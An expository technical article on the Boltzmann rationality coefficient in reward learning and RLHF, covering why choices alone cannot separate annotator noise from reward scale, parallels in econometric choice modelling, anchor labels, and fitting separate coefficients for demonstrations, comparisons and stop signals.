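# What a single Boltzmann rationality coefficient hides about human feedback

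## The Boltzmann choice model and its coefficient

Reward learning is the part of machine learning that infers what people want from the feedback they give. It produces a reward function, which assigns a number to each possible behaviour of a robot or program, with higher numbers for behaviour that people prefer. Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error towards a high score) can then search for behaviour that earns a lot of reward. Engineers can also write the reward function by hand, but Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) explain in *MAVRL* that this often goes wrong because subtle preferences and trade-offs are hard to encode, and small mistakes in the encoding can lead to unsafe behaviour.

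The best-known application is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to train large language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual pipeline. A language model first learns to imitate answers that people wrote. Annotators then compare pairs of its answers to the same prompt, and the developers fit a reward model, a network that scores answers, to those comparisons. Finally, the developers train the language model to give answers that score highly. They use comparisons because people often find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. In robotics, the feedback is more varied. A person may demonstrate a task, push a robot arm aside or press an emergency stop.

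To learn from human feedback, a system needs an assumption about how feedback depends on reward that allows for mistakes. If the system took every choice as proof that the chosen option was better, one mistaken choice would permanently rule out the correct reward function. Most researchers use the Boltzmann model, in which people choose better options more often than worse ones and a single number sets how much more often.

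### The formula

Suppose a person picks one option c from a set C, and r(c) is the reward of that option. Under the Boltzmann model the probability of the pick is

P(c) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′)),

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C and makes the probabilities add up to one. The number β is the rationality coefficient. At β = 0 every exponential equals 1, so all options are equally likely and the choice carries no information about reward. As β goes to infinity, the best option takes all the probability. Some authors work with the inverse, 1/β, and call it the temperature; a high temperature means noisy choices.

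With only two options, A and B, the formula simplifies to

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (r(A) − r(B)))) = σ(β × reward gap).

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when its input is zero. The choice probability depends on the rewards only through their difference, the reward gap. If the better option is ahead by 1, the person picks it 62% of the time at β = 0.5, 73% at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 5. The table also includes a smaller and a larger gap for illustration.

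| β | Gap of 0.1 | Gap of 1 | Gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51% | 62% | 82% |
| 1 | 52% | 73% | 95% |
| 5 | 62% | 99.3% | over 99.99% |

Even a careful person, with β = 5, does little better than a coin toss when the options are almost equally good. This is sensible, because mistakes should become rarer as the difference in value between the options grows.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes another way to derive the same formula. It assumes that the person sees each option's value with some random error and picks the option that looks best. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side, the person's choices follow the Boltzmann formula exactly. The coefficient β then sets the size of the errors. Their standard deviation is about 1.28/β in units of reward, which is a little over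 one unit at β = 1 and about a quarter of a unit at β = 5. On this reading, β describes how precisely the person judges value, and that precision is the same for every option.

Economists call this formula the multinomial logit model, and the version for pairs is the Bradley–Terry model. The symbol β has a different meaning in direct preference optimization, a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. As Liu and colleagues derive it, that β is the strength of a penalty for departing from the original model, not a measure of anyone's reliability.

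### Reading every kind of feedback as a choice

The options are obvious in a comparison, but much less so when someone grabs a robot's arm or switches the machine off. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, argue that the formula also covers these cases if the researcher specifies a choice set and a grounding. The choice set contains the options from which the person picked, whether or not anyone displayed them. The grounding maps each option to the trajectory it stands for, which is a sequence of states and actions such as one path of a robot. The grounding is necessary because only trajectories have rewards. The sentence "Do not go over the water" has no reward of its own, but the model can score it by the average reward of the paths that keep off the water.

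In a comparison the choice set holds the two trajectories on display, ξ₁ and ξ₂, and each stands for itself. The likelihood, meaning the probability of the feedback under a given reward function, is

P(ξ₁) = exp(β r(ξ₁)) / [exp(β r(ξ₁)) + exp(β r(ξ₂))].

In a demonstration the person shows one trajectory, ξ_D, and nobody displays any alternatives. Jeon and colleagues take the choice set to be every trajectory the person could have shown:

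P(ξ_D) = exp(β r(ξ_D)) / Σ exp(β r(ξ)), with the sum over all possible trajectories ξ.

For a stop signal the options are to press the button or to do nothing. Doing nothing stands for the path the robot was going to take, ξ_R. Pressing the button at time t stands for the path ξ_halt, in which the robot moves as it did up to t and then stays where it is:

P(off) = exp(β r(ξ_halt)) / [exp(β r(ξ_halt)) + exp(β r(ξ_R))].

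So a stop signal becomes a comparison between standing still and carrying on. The system learns from it by Bayes' rule, multiplying each candidate reward function's prior probability by the likelihood of the feedback and then rescaling. Suppose a robot starts with two equally likely hypotheses: crossing the carpet is worse than standing still by 1, or it is better by 1. The robot heads for the carpet and its owner presses stop. The probability that the carpet is off limits rises from 50% to 73% with β = 1 and to 99.3% with β = 5, but stays at 50% with β = 0. β therefore sets how much weight the learner gives the feedback. In the limit of infinite β, each piece of feedback becomes a hard constraint that the chosen trajectory must have at least as much reward as the alternatives. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026)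 uses this limit to express demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and stop signals as linear inequalities on the reward.

The three likelihoods look alike, but the same β gives different error rates in each. Suppose one of a hundred possible paths is better by 1 than the other 99, which are equally good. At β = 1, a person comparing the best path with any other picks it 73% of the time. A person giving a demonstration picks it less than 3% of the time, because the other 99 paths together take most of the probability. To demonstrate the best path 73% of the time, the person would need a β of about 5.6. In general, how often someone errs at a given β depends on the choice set.

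The researcher also decides what the choice set contains. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, object that nobody can select a whole trajectory in advance when the environment responds partly at random. They therefore model a demonstration as a series of separate choices, one for each action, and score each action by the long-run reward expected after it. The likelihood of the demonstration is the product of the probabilities of these choices. They also treat the stop signal as a choice among all the moments at which the person could have stopped the robot, so their denominator has one term for every time step, whereas Jeon and colleagues' has only two terms.

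Baur and colleagues go further and drop the choice reading for stop signals, while keeping Boltzmann likelihoods for comparisons and demonstrations. In their model, the probability of a stop at each step grows with the quality the robot has already lost through poor actions, and a separate parameter sets how unforgiving the person is. The person therefore stops the robot because of what it has already done, whereas in Jeon and colleagues' model the person stops it because of where it is about to go. Both accounts are believable, but depending on which one it assumes, the robot would blame a different part of its path. Jeon and colleagues warn that an implicit choice set is risky, since nobody observes it and a wrong guess can make the learned reward worse.

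### Why an exponential?

Many formulas would favour better options over worse ones. To defend this one, Jeon and colleagues start from Herbert Simon's idea that people satisfice, which means they settle for a good enough option instead of searching for the best. They formalise this by assuming that, over many choices from the same set, the person's average reward falls short of the best available reward by some amount ε.

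Many probability distributions have that average. The derivation chooses among them using the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the most spread-out distribution that fits the known facts, because choosing any other would assume extra information. This means maximising the entropy, −Σ P(c) log P(c), subject to the conditions that the probabilities add up to one and that the average reward equals the best reward minus ε. With a multiplier β on the reward condition, setting the derivative with respect to each P(c) to zero gives log P(c) = β r(c) + constant, which is the Boltzmann formula.

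The coefficient β and the shortfall ε therefore determine each other. As ε shrinks to zero, β goes to infinity. When ε equals the loss from picking at random, β is zero. When ε is larger than that, β is negative, which describes a person who is most likely to pick the worst option. With two options and a reward gap of 1, the values of β used above (0.5, 1 and 5) give average losses of 0.38, 0.27 and 0.007.

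The maximum-entropy argument justifies the shape of the distribution for one choice set, if the average loss is all that anyone knows about the person. It does not show that β stays the same from one choice set to the next. If someone always loses 0.27 on average, their β is 1 when the reward gap between two options is 1, but about 0.36 when the gap is 10. Conversely, if β stays at 1, the average loss at a gap of 10 drops below a thousandth. A constant average loss and a constant β are therefore different hypotheses about people, and the argument gives no reason to prefer the second.

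*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) mentions another defence, a derivation from thermodynamics in which a decision-maker has to spend energy to find out which option is best, but argues that noise around a rational choice cannot account for all the ways in which people fail to act optimally. The formula is also convenient because, as the *Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes, its gradient has a closed form, which makes it easy to train a reward model with it.

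### One number in practice

β determines how far a system trusts its teachers, but it gets little attention. Ghosal and colleagues found that earlier work usually set it in one of two ways. Some researchers leave β out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1, as in Christiano and colleagues' influential 2017 work on learning from comparisons. Others pick one fixed value, often by rule of thumb, and use it for every type of feedback. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, still describe β as typically a fixed constant that reflects an assumption that annotators are equally reliable, and Larian and colleagues use the same β in their formulas for all four of their feedback types.

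Christiano and colleagues adjusted the Boltzmann model by assuming that people follow it 90% of the time and answer at random otherwise. Under this assumption, people choose the better option only 95% of the time even when the reward gap is enormous. In the plain formula, the error rate approaches zero as the gap grows, so no positive value of β can account for someone who occasionally clicks the wrong button.

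Setting β to 1 may be a harmless convention or a real claim about people, depending on whether anything else fixes the unit in which reward is measured. Holding it constant is a real claim in either case, and it bundles together several assumptions:

- Noise depends on the reward gap and on nothing else. Two short replies and two long legal arguments with the same gap get the same error rate, although the arguments are much harder to judge.
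- Every person is equally reliable. Liu and colleagues point out that annotators in fact differ in expertise, attention and consistency. Giving each annotator a separate β relaxes this assumption, but it still treats a person who knows medicine and not law as equally dependable on both.
- A person's reliability does not change over time, so the three-hundredth comparison of the day is as trustworthy as the third.
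- If the constant also covers several feedback types, showing a robot how to pour tea is no noisier than saying which of two attempts was better. Studies that fit β separately for each type test this directly.
- Errors are random. Horter and colleagues observe that a fixed β treats departures from the reward as uniform noise, which leaves no place for errors that lean in a predictable direction.
- It makes no difference how alike the options are. Two routes that differ by a single step and two routes through different parts of a city get the same choice probabilities if their rewards match. The formula also fixes the odds between any two options regardless of what else is in the choice set, a property known as independence of irrelevant alternatives, so a near-copy of one route counts as a full extra option and takes probability from all the others.

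## Why choices alone do not separate noise from reward scale

Choices by themselves never fix the unit in which reward is measured. In the Boltzmann formula β only ever multiplies a reward, and for any positive number k

β × r = (kβ) × (r/k).

Under the Boltzmann model, the log-odds of choosing A over B (the logarithm of the ratio between the two choice probabilities) equal β times the reward gap. Doubling β and halving every reward therefore leaves every choice probability unchanged. Someone who picks A over B 73% of the time may have β = 1 and a reward gap of 1, or β = 10 and a gap of 0.1. Asking the same question a million times gives a more precise estimate of the product, but it does not separate β from the gap.

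Asking about more options reveals their ranking and relative spacing, but not the unit of reward. If the log-odds are 2 between A and B and 1 between B and C, the first reward gap is twice the second, whatever β is. In statistics, data identify a quantity if only one value of it is compatible with the probabilities behind the data. Choices identify the product β × r but neither factor. Even the sign of β is an assumption, because someone who prefers A and has β = 1 makes the same choices as someone who prefers B by the same amount and has β = −1. In the carpet example above, β made a difference only because the two hypotheses specified the size of the reward in advance.

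Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, note that one can fold the noise level into the reward values, and they argue that a reward model only has to put answers in the right order. The right order is enough for a developer who uses the model to pick the best of ten answers, but the unit of reward matters when reward is traded off against something else. In the final stage of RLHF, as Liu and colleagues describe it, developers maximise reward r minus τ times a measure of how far the language model has moved from its starting point. The solution multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/τ) and rescales, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving τ. A developer who tunes τ by trial and error therefore corrects for a wrong overall unit, even unknowingly. But the same τ applies to all prompts, so tuning it cannot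 correct for a unit that differs between prompts.

### A coefficient that varies with the prompt

Suppose that people judge some prompts more reliably than others, so that β depends on the prompt x. The probability of preferring answer y₁ to answer y₂ is then

P(y₁ over y₂) = σ(β(x) × [r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]).

The reward r′(x, y) = β(x) r(x, y), with a constant β of 1, gives the same choice probabilities as the original r and β(x) for every pair of answers to every prompt. So if annotators only compare answers to the same prompt, as is usual, and the reward model can assign any values at each prompt, no number of comparisons can show whether or how β varies between prompts.

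For example, suppose that annotators choose the better of two customer emails 88% of the time and the better of two legal memos 62% of the time. Perhaps the reward gap is 2 in both cases, and the annotators have β = 1 for emails and 0.25 for memos because memos are hard to judge. Or perhaps β is 1 throughout and the memos are closer in quality, with a gap of 0.5. A learner with a fixed β always adopts the second explanation, so it mistakes annotators' unreliability for a small difference in reward.

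Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, observed the corresponding effect in trained reward models. They used data sets in which several annotators had judged each pair, and trained one Bradley–Terry model on the share of votes for each answer and another on the majority verdict alone. The model trained on vote shares learned smaller reward gaps because it had no other way to represent disagreement.

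A natural response is to let the model learn the noise as well. In the Gaussian reward model that Fang and colleagues study, each answer has an average reward r and a standard deviation s, which measures how widely judgments of that answer vary. The probability of preferring the first answer is

P(y₁ over y₂) = Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic function. Fang and colleagues prove that multiplying every r and every s by the same positive constant changes none of these probabilities. Their proposition concerns one constant for the whole data set. But both answers in a comparison belong to the same prompt, so the same algebra allows a different constant for each prompt. In their experiments, the Gaussian model trained on preferences alone performed about as well as the Bradley–Terry model, and its estimates of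 r and s remained strongly correlated.

### Mixing careful and careless answers

Unlike a uniform change of β, a mixture of different coefficients has a detectable effect on the data, although the effect is hard to interpret. The table shows an illustrative calculation in which half of the answers come from people with β = 4 and half from people with β = 0.25. The last column gives the β that someone would infer from the pooled answers at each reward gap.

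| Reward gap | β = 4 | β = 0.25 | Pooled | Implied β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.2% | 56.2% | 77.2% | 1.22 |
| 2 | 99.97% | 62.2% | 81.1% | 0.73 |
| 3 | over 99.99% | 67.9% | 84.0% | 0.55 |

No single β fits all three rows. Careful people are already right almost every time at a gap of 1, so a wider gap helps almost only the careless half, and pooled accuracy rises much more slowly than the Boltzmann formula predicts. If a data set contains equally many comparisons with gaps of 1 and 3, the best-fitting single β is about 0.66. With that value, the formula predicts 66% accuracy at a gap of 1 and 88% at a gap of 3, but the true figures are 77% and 84%. It therefore underestimates people's reliability on close calls and overestimates it on easy ones.

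Adjusting the rewards does not fix the problem here. If options A, B and C have true rewards of 3, 2 and 0, the pooled answers with β fixed at 1 imply a gap of 1.22 between A and B and 1.46 between B and C, so the gap between A and C should be 2.68. The direct comparison of A with C implies a gap of only 1.66. No three rewards can produce all three gaps, so a researcher with enough comparisons would notice that the model does not fit.

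Working out what is wrong is harder. The curve would also flatten if people answered at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assume, or if a single annotator were careful in the morning and careless in the afternoon. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) reports a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices cannot identify the mix of preferences in a varied group of annotators, and that rankings of three or more answers are needed. Anonymous pairwise choices give only the average probability for each pair. A ranking also shows which judgments came from the same person.

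### The scale parameter in economics

Economists who study choices met this problem decades earlier. They call β the scale parameter and call reward "utility". In transport research, the problem arose when researchers tried to combine two kinds of data. Records of actual trips show real behaviour, but time and cost tend to rise together in them, and they omit services that do not exist yet. Surveys about hypothetical trips avoid both difficulties, but the answers may be more or less noisy than real decisions. Bradley and Daly report in *Uses of the Logit Scaling Approach in Stated Preference Analysis* that Ben-Akiva and Morikawa developed a procedure in 1990 for estimating the difference in scale between such sources.

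In *Forecasting Intercity Rail Ridership Using Revealed Preference and Stated Preference Data*, Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and Yamada combined data on real trips with survey answers from passengers choosing between train, bus and car. They assumed that travel time and cost have the same coefficients in both sources, and multiplied the survey utilities by an unknown factor μ. The survey alone cannot separate μ from the coefficients, but fitting both sources jointly can. μ is then the size of the effect that time and cost have on the log-odds in the survey, relative to their effect in real trips. A value below 1 would have meant that the survey answers were noisier than the real choices. Their estimate was 1.33, which was not significantly different from 1.

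The procedure recovers only the ratio between two noise levels, and the accuracy of that ratio depends on the assumption that the two sources share coefficients. Bradley and Daly require at least two shared coefficients. If there were only one, a researcher could attribute any difference between the sources to scale, whereas a single scale factor might not be able to explain the differences in two coefficients.

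The assumption of shared coefficients arguably did fail in the rail study. Dividing the time coefficient by the cost coefficient gives the value of an hour's travel, and μ cancels out of that ratio. For business trips, Morikawa and colleagues obtained about 1,500 yen from real trips and about 400 yen from the survey. A difference in noise cannot produce that gap, although both time coefficients were imprecise. In their published results, sharing the coefficients removed three parameters and lowered the log-likelihood, a measure of how well a model fits, by 7.2. A standard likelihood-ratio test would reject the restriction at the 1% level, though it overstates the evidence here because some travellers answered several questions.

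Swait and Louviere (1993), in *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison*, brought the issue to marketing research, where people were comparing coefficients from different data sets without allowing for noise. If two groups have identical tastes but one chooses more noisily, their estimated coefficients will differ in size. Swait and Louviere proposed a test that distinguishes differences in scale from differences in the underlying coefficients and can be run with ordinary software.

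The noise level can also change within a single survey. Bradley and Daly analysed how about 300 bus commuters in Stockholm ranked nine versions of the service. They treated each ranking as a series of choices, with the commuter picking the best of nine, then the best of the remaining eight, and so on. With the scale set to 1 for the first choice, it fell to 0.73 at the second and 0.24 at the eighth. When they repeated the analysis on simulated rankings with constant noise, none of the scales differed significantly from 1, so the method alone had not produced the decline.

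Ignoring the decline distorted the relative weights of the attributes as well as their unit. One change of buses mattered 0.59 times as much as a 20% fare increase in the pooled model, but 1.07 times as much when each rank had its own scale. Fitting a completely separate model to each rank significantly improved the fit again, which suggests that people also used different criteria for the options near the bottom.

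### Noise or taste?

These studies compare groups or stages that the researcher can tell apart. Other researchers tried to let both noise level and taste vary randomly from person to person. Fiebig and colleagues explain in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* that these researchers suspected much of the apparent variation in taste was only variation in scale, with all of a person's coefficients larger or smaller together.

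Hess and Rose (2012), in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, accept that people may well differ in noise but argue that random coefficients models cannot measure it. If some people are noisier than others, their coefficients for time and cost will both be closer to zero, so the strengths of the two tastes will be correlated across the population. But tastes can be correlated for other reasons. Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, give the example of appliance buyers who respond strongly to both rebates and cheap financing. Researchers can estimate the overall correlation from the data, but not how much of it comes from noise.

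Hess and Rose showed this with 17,020 route choices by 2,197 people in Denmark. In a model with normally distributed tastes, letting the noise level vary randomly across people improved the log-likelihood by about 307 units with one extra parameter. Hess and Rose argued that this does not prove people differ in noise, as earlier researchers would have concluded, because multiplying two random quantities also produces a more flexible distribution, which may fit better whether or not people differ in noise.

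Hess and Rose therefore repeated the exercise with lognormal distributions, which are skewed and always positive. The product of two lognormal variables is also lognormal, so the extra flexibility disappears. A model with independent tastes and a random noise level reached a log-likelihood of −9,326.45. A model with correlated tastes and no separate noise level reached −9,326.70 with the same number of parameters. They show that the two models are mathematically the same, even though the first describes a population with enormous differences in noise and the second describes one with no such differences. They attribute the small gap in log-likelihood to simulation error.

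Similarly, an annotator whose choices respond only weakly to accuracy, clarity and politeness may be careless, or may care little about all three. Hess and Train point to another possibility, because "noise" includes every influence on the choice that the model omits. If a reward model cannot represent humour, an annotator who consistently rewards it would look unreliable.

### What can fix the scale

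The most direct solution is to use a known reward, as calibration experiments do. If a researcher tells people that option A earns 10 points and option B earns 9, and they choose A 88% of the time, the log-odds are 2 and β is 2 per point. This gives an actual value of β rather than just a ratio, but using that value elsewhere assumes that people pursue their own aims about as reliably as they pursue points someone else assigned.

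If several people judge the same items by the same reward function, a researcher can estimate their relative reliability. In the pooling example, suppose the researcher records who gave each answer. At a reward gap of 1, the log-odds are 4 for the careful annotator and 0.25 for the careless one, so the careful annotator's β is 16 times as high. Liu and colleagues review several methods that give each annotator a separate coefficient and all of them one reward function. The researcher still has to fix the overall unit, for instance by setting the average coefficient to 1. Researchers can also compare the noise in a person's demonstrations and comparisons if both reflect the same reward, as in the example of real trips and survey answers.

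The assumption of a common reward is partly testable. A difference in noise multiplies all of a person's log-odds by the same factor, so if one annotator's log-odds are twice another's on some questions and half on others, the two must differ in more than a constant β. Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it because, as the Danish study implies, people whose tastes are all stronger by the same factor would also pass.

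A reward shared across prompts helps identify a coefficient that depends on the prompt. Suppose the reward model requires a factual error to lower the reward by the same amount wherever it occurs. If removing one error makes an answer win 88% of the time among short emails and 62% among legal memos, with everything else equal, then β is about four times as high for emails. This inference is wrong if an error actually lowers the reward four times as much in an email as in a memo. A large neural network that scores each prompt and answer together can learn either version. Liu and colleagues mention models in which reliability varies with the type of context or the annotator's background, and they list as an open question the conditions under which sparse and conflicting comparisons identify such quantities.

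Comparisons between answers to different prompts could supply some of the missing information. If people compare each of two emails with the same legal memo, the difference between the two log-odds is proportional to the reward gap between the emails. Comparing two memos with the same email likewise gives the gap between the memos. If the noise level is constant across these cross-prompt judgments, both gaps are in a common unit, and the researcher can work out the relative β for emails and memos from ordinary comparisons within each prompt. That assumption is questionable, because it is odd to ask whether an email is better than a memo. Sun and colleagues recommend cross-prompt comparisons for a different reason, which is that they can make reward modelling more effective.

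Measurements other than the choice itself can also help. Hess and Rose suggest explaining the scale by observable characteristics of the person or the choice task, or adding separate measurements that depend on the same scale, such as indicators of how engaged a respondent was. Response times can also help if a model specifies how decision speed depends on the reward gap. Hess and Rose warn that the measured "scale" may still reflect something else. For example, answers to a question about respondents' interest in the survey could reflect how much they care about the topic as well as how carefully they answered.

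### Anchor labels

Fang and colleagues propose asking about single answers as well as pairs. Their anchor labels record whether an answer exceeds a low threshold τ₁ and whether it exceeds a higher threshold τ₂, which amounts to rating it bad, normal or good. In the Gaussian model, the probability of exceeding threshold τ is Φ((r − τ)/s). Two thresholds give two equations for the two unknowns. If z₁ and z₂ are the values at which Φ equals the two observed probabilities, the solution is

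s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s z₁.

With thresholds of 0 and 1, if 84% of judgments place an answer above the low threshold and 50% place it above the high one, then z₁ is about 1 and z₂ is 0, so r and s are both about 1. If the shares for a second answer are 60% and 50%, r is again about 1 but s is about 4. The two answers have the same average quality, but judgments of the second are about four times as spread out. Comparisons alone could not have shown this, because they provide no fixed points on the scale.

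This works only if the thresholds are the same for every prompt. If people expect more of a legal memo than of an email before they call it good, the unit again varies with the prompt. The standard deviation s also combines careless errors with disagreement about what makes an answer good, so it is not simply the inverse of a rationality coefficient.

In simulations, where Fang and colleagues knew the true values, the model with two anchors recovered both the mean and the variance, while models trained only on preferences did not. The tests on real data are harder to interpret. Existing preference data sets rarely contain ratings of single answers, so Fang and colleagues generated the anchor labels with an existing reward model or with language models acting as judges. On the MultiPref data set, the model with anchors from the judge DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 80.4% accuracy on the RewardBench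 benchmark, compared with 71.7% for the Bradley–Terry model and 73.2% for the Gaussian model without anchors. On the PPE-P benchmark, the same anchored model scored 58.2% and the Bradley–Terry model 59.3%. The anchors also gave the model extra information about which answers are good, so higher accuracy may not mean that it separated noise from reward better. And because the labels came from thresholds on a machine's scores, they tied the scale to those scores rather than to any measurement of how reliably people judge.

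## Separate coefficients for demonstrations, comparisons and stop signals

A researcher can run a calibration experiment for each feedback type to measure how reliably people choose. But the resulting coefficients are not directly comparable, because the same β implies different error rates in different types of feedback, as the example of the hundred paths showed.

Part of the difference comes from the quantity that β multiplies. In a comparison, β multiplies the difference in total reward between two trajectories, while in Ghosal and colleagues' model of a demonstration it multiplies the long-run value of each action. Suppose that at every step across a grid, one of four moves is better by 1 than the other three. A person with β = 3.3 picks the best move 90% of the time, but has only a 7% chance of picking it 25 times in a row. With the same β, the person picks the better of two trajectories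 96% of the time if their total rewards differ by 1. In Ghosal and colleagues' model of a stop signal, neighbouring moments differ only by the reward of a single step, so someone with a moderate β will often press a little early or late.

Researchers may also use different units of reward for different types of feedback. When Baur and colleagues simulate comparisons, they multiply a β of 5 by the difference in average reward per step. This is the same as a β of 0.5 per unit of total reward on their ten-step segments and about 0.16 on their 32-step segments. For demonstrations in grid environments, they multiply a β of 10 by long-run action values. The higher β for demonstrations therefore doesn't mean that their simulated demonstrations are more reliable than their comparisons.

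The effect of the number of options follows a simple rule. If one option is worth 1 and n others are worth 0, a person picks the best one 90% of the time when

exp(β) / (exp(β) + n) = 0.9, which gives β = ln 9 + ln n.

Choosing the best option 90% of the time, when each alternative is worth one unit less reward, requires a β of 2.20 with one alternative, 4.50 with ten and 9.10 with a thousand. If a demonstration is modelled as a choice among whole paths, dividing the researcher's map of the same room into smaller squares creates more possible paths, so equally good demonstrations imply a higher β.

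### Fitting β to each type

Ghosal and colleagues tested whether it helps to estimate β separately for demonstrations, comparisons and stop signals. Their main environment is a 10-by-10 grid. The bottom-right square is the goal, and every other square has one of four colours. A reward function assigns each colour a number, which the agent earns when it lands on that colour. The four numbers form a unit vector, and the learner considers 1,000 such vectors, which is few enough to apply Bayes' rule exactly. Movement is slightly random, with a transition noise of 0.1.

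For calibration, Ghosal and colleagues used four randomly chosen reward functions and asked for feedback five times on each, so the estimate for each type rests on 20 pieces of feedback. They then chose the β that maximises the log-likelihood, which for a single choice c is

β r(c) − log Σ exp(β r(c′)).

Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best-fitting β makes the model's expected reward equal the reward people actually obtained, averaged over the calibration questions. The method therefore measures how far people fall short of the best choice and converts that shortfall into β.

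Suppose all 20 calibration questions are comparisons with a reward gap of 1. A person who answers 15 correctly has an estimated β of ln 3, or about 1.10. With 19 correct answers the estimate is 2.94, and with 20 it is infinite because the data contain no mistakes. The estimate for 15 correct answers is also rough, with an approximate 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 2.1. Larger reward gaps can give more precise estimates, as long as people still make some mistakes. Demonstrations contain more data, since each one is a series of choices.

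With simulated people who followed the Boltzmann model exactly, the mean error in the fitted β was 0.054 for demonstrations, 0.06 for comparisons and 0.048 for stop signals. How accurate that is depends on the true value, since an error of 0.05 is half of a β of 0.1 but only 0.5% of a β of 10. These simulations were also a best case for the method, because it fitted the same model that had generated the data. When the simulated people were very noisy, using fitted coefficients generally led to better learned rewards than using a default of 1.

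### When a comparison is more informative than a demonstration

Ghosal and colleagues found that the advantage of demonstrations over comparisons depends on β. A demonstration seems to contain more information because the person has picked one path out of all possible paths, while the answer to a comparison provides at most one bit, as Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2021) point out in *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback*. Ghosal and colleagues gave every type of feedback the same β and calculated the expected information gain of the best available question of each type, meaning how much the answer should reduce the learner's uncertainty about the reward. Demonstrations were the most informative at high β, but comparisons beat them at low β.

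To explain this, they built a toy environment in which some choices reveal a lot about the reward and many reveal little. For a similar example with food, suppose a cook wants to learn the taste of a guest who either loves or hates one ingredient, which is either salt or garlic. The four possibilities are equally likely, so the cook needs two bits of information to be certain. For each ingredient, the menu has two extreme dishes, one full of it and one without any, and 18 milder ones, nine leaning each way. To a guest who loves salt, the saltiest dish is worth 2, the saltless one −2, each mildly salty dish 1, each dish that is low in salt −1, and every garlic dish 0.5. The other three tastes work the same way.

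In a demonstration, the guest can order any of the 40 dishes. In a comparison, the cook offers the guest a choice between the saltiest dish and the saltless one. The table shows an illustrative calculation of how many bits of information the cook should expect from each.

| β | Comparison | Demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1.42 |

At β = 0.5, the guest orders one of the four extreme dishes only 12% of the time. Most orders are for milder dishes, which a guest with any of the four tastes could plausibly have chosen. The comparison excludes those dishes. However, there is a 50% chance that the guest cares only about garlic, in which case the answer about salt is a coin toss, so the comparison can provide at most half a bit of information on average. At β = 3, the guest orders an extreme dish 61% of the time, and the order usually reveals both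 the ingredient and the direction.

In Ghosal and colleagues' numerical example, the switch occurred at a β of about 1. They also show that if the robot has only one ingredient to learn about and the menu contains milder dishes, comparisons are more informative at every β. There is therefore no universal β above which a robot should ask for demonstrations, because the better choice also depends on how many aspects of the reward are uncertain and how many uninformative options a demonstrator could choose.

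The ranking can also reverse without any noise. Larian and colleagues compared the feedback types in the limit of infinite β. With a budget of five queries, demonstrations ruled out the most reward functions, because each one implies that every action in it was at least as good as the alternatives. With unlimited feedback, comparisons ruled out the most, because they can also rank trajectories that no good demonstrator would show.

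### Choosing which type to ask for

A robot that can choose between feedback types uses β twice, first to predict how informative each possible question would be and then to interpret the answer. To separate these roles, Ghosal and colleagues simulated all four combinations of using the true coefficients or the default at each step.

In the main test, the true β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for stop signals, and the default was 1 for all three. The right coefficients were particularly important for choosing questions. A robot with the right values asks for comparisons, which are nearly free of error in this test. If it then interprets the answers with a β of 1, it gives them too little weight, but they still move its estimate in the right direction.

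In another test, the default was 10 and the true values were 1 for demonstrations, 0.5 for comparisons and 0.1 for stop signals. The robot still mostly asked for demonstrations when it had the wrong coefficients, so its choice of questions suffered less. But it interpreted those demonstrations with a coefficient ten times too high, and that made more difference. In a third test, the default was again too high, but comparisons had the highest true β, and the coefficients mattered both for choosing questions and for interpreting the answers.

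These tests gave the robot either the exact coefficients or the default, so they show how much it helps to know β exactly, but not how much a rough estimate from 20 answers would help.

### The user study

Ghosal and colleagues then tested seven people, aged 21 to 58, in the coloured grid. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The screen showed each reward function as a table of points per colour, and reaching the goal earned 250 points.

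The researchers deliberately made the demonstrations hard. The game ran at six steps per second, and if a participant didn't press a key in time, the agent kept sliding in its last direction. The comparisons were easy because participants had unlimited time, saw both paths traced on the map, and could read how many steps each path took on each colour.

To test the method, Ghosal and colleagues fitted β to a person's feedback on four of the reward functions and used it to infer the fifth. Repeating this for each reward function gave 35 trials. Compared with a β of 1, the fitted β improved reward learning from demonstrations (p = 0.02), and the improvement was clearest when the learner could choose between the two types of feedback (p = 0.0001). The difference was not significant for comparisons alone (p = 0.34), as participants made few mistakes.

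The p-values are probably too small, because the 35 trials came from only seven people and trials from the same person share most of their calibration data. A sign test that counted each person once could not give a p-value below 0.016, even with an improvement for all seven. Everyone also gave all their demonstrations first, so practice with the point tables may have made the comparisons more accurate.

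The meaning of the default β, 1 per point, also depends on how the researchers happened to scale the points. If they had displayed all rewards ten times as large, people would presumably have played the same way, but using the default would have meant placing ten times as much trust in their choices. Some of the benefit of fitting β may therefore come from getting the units right.

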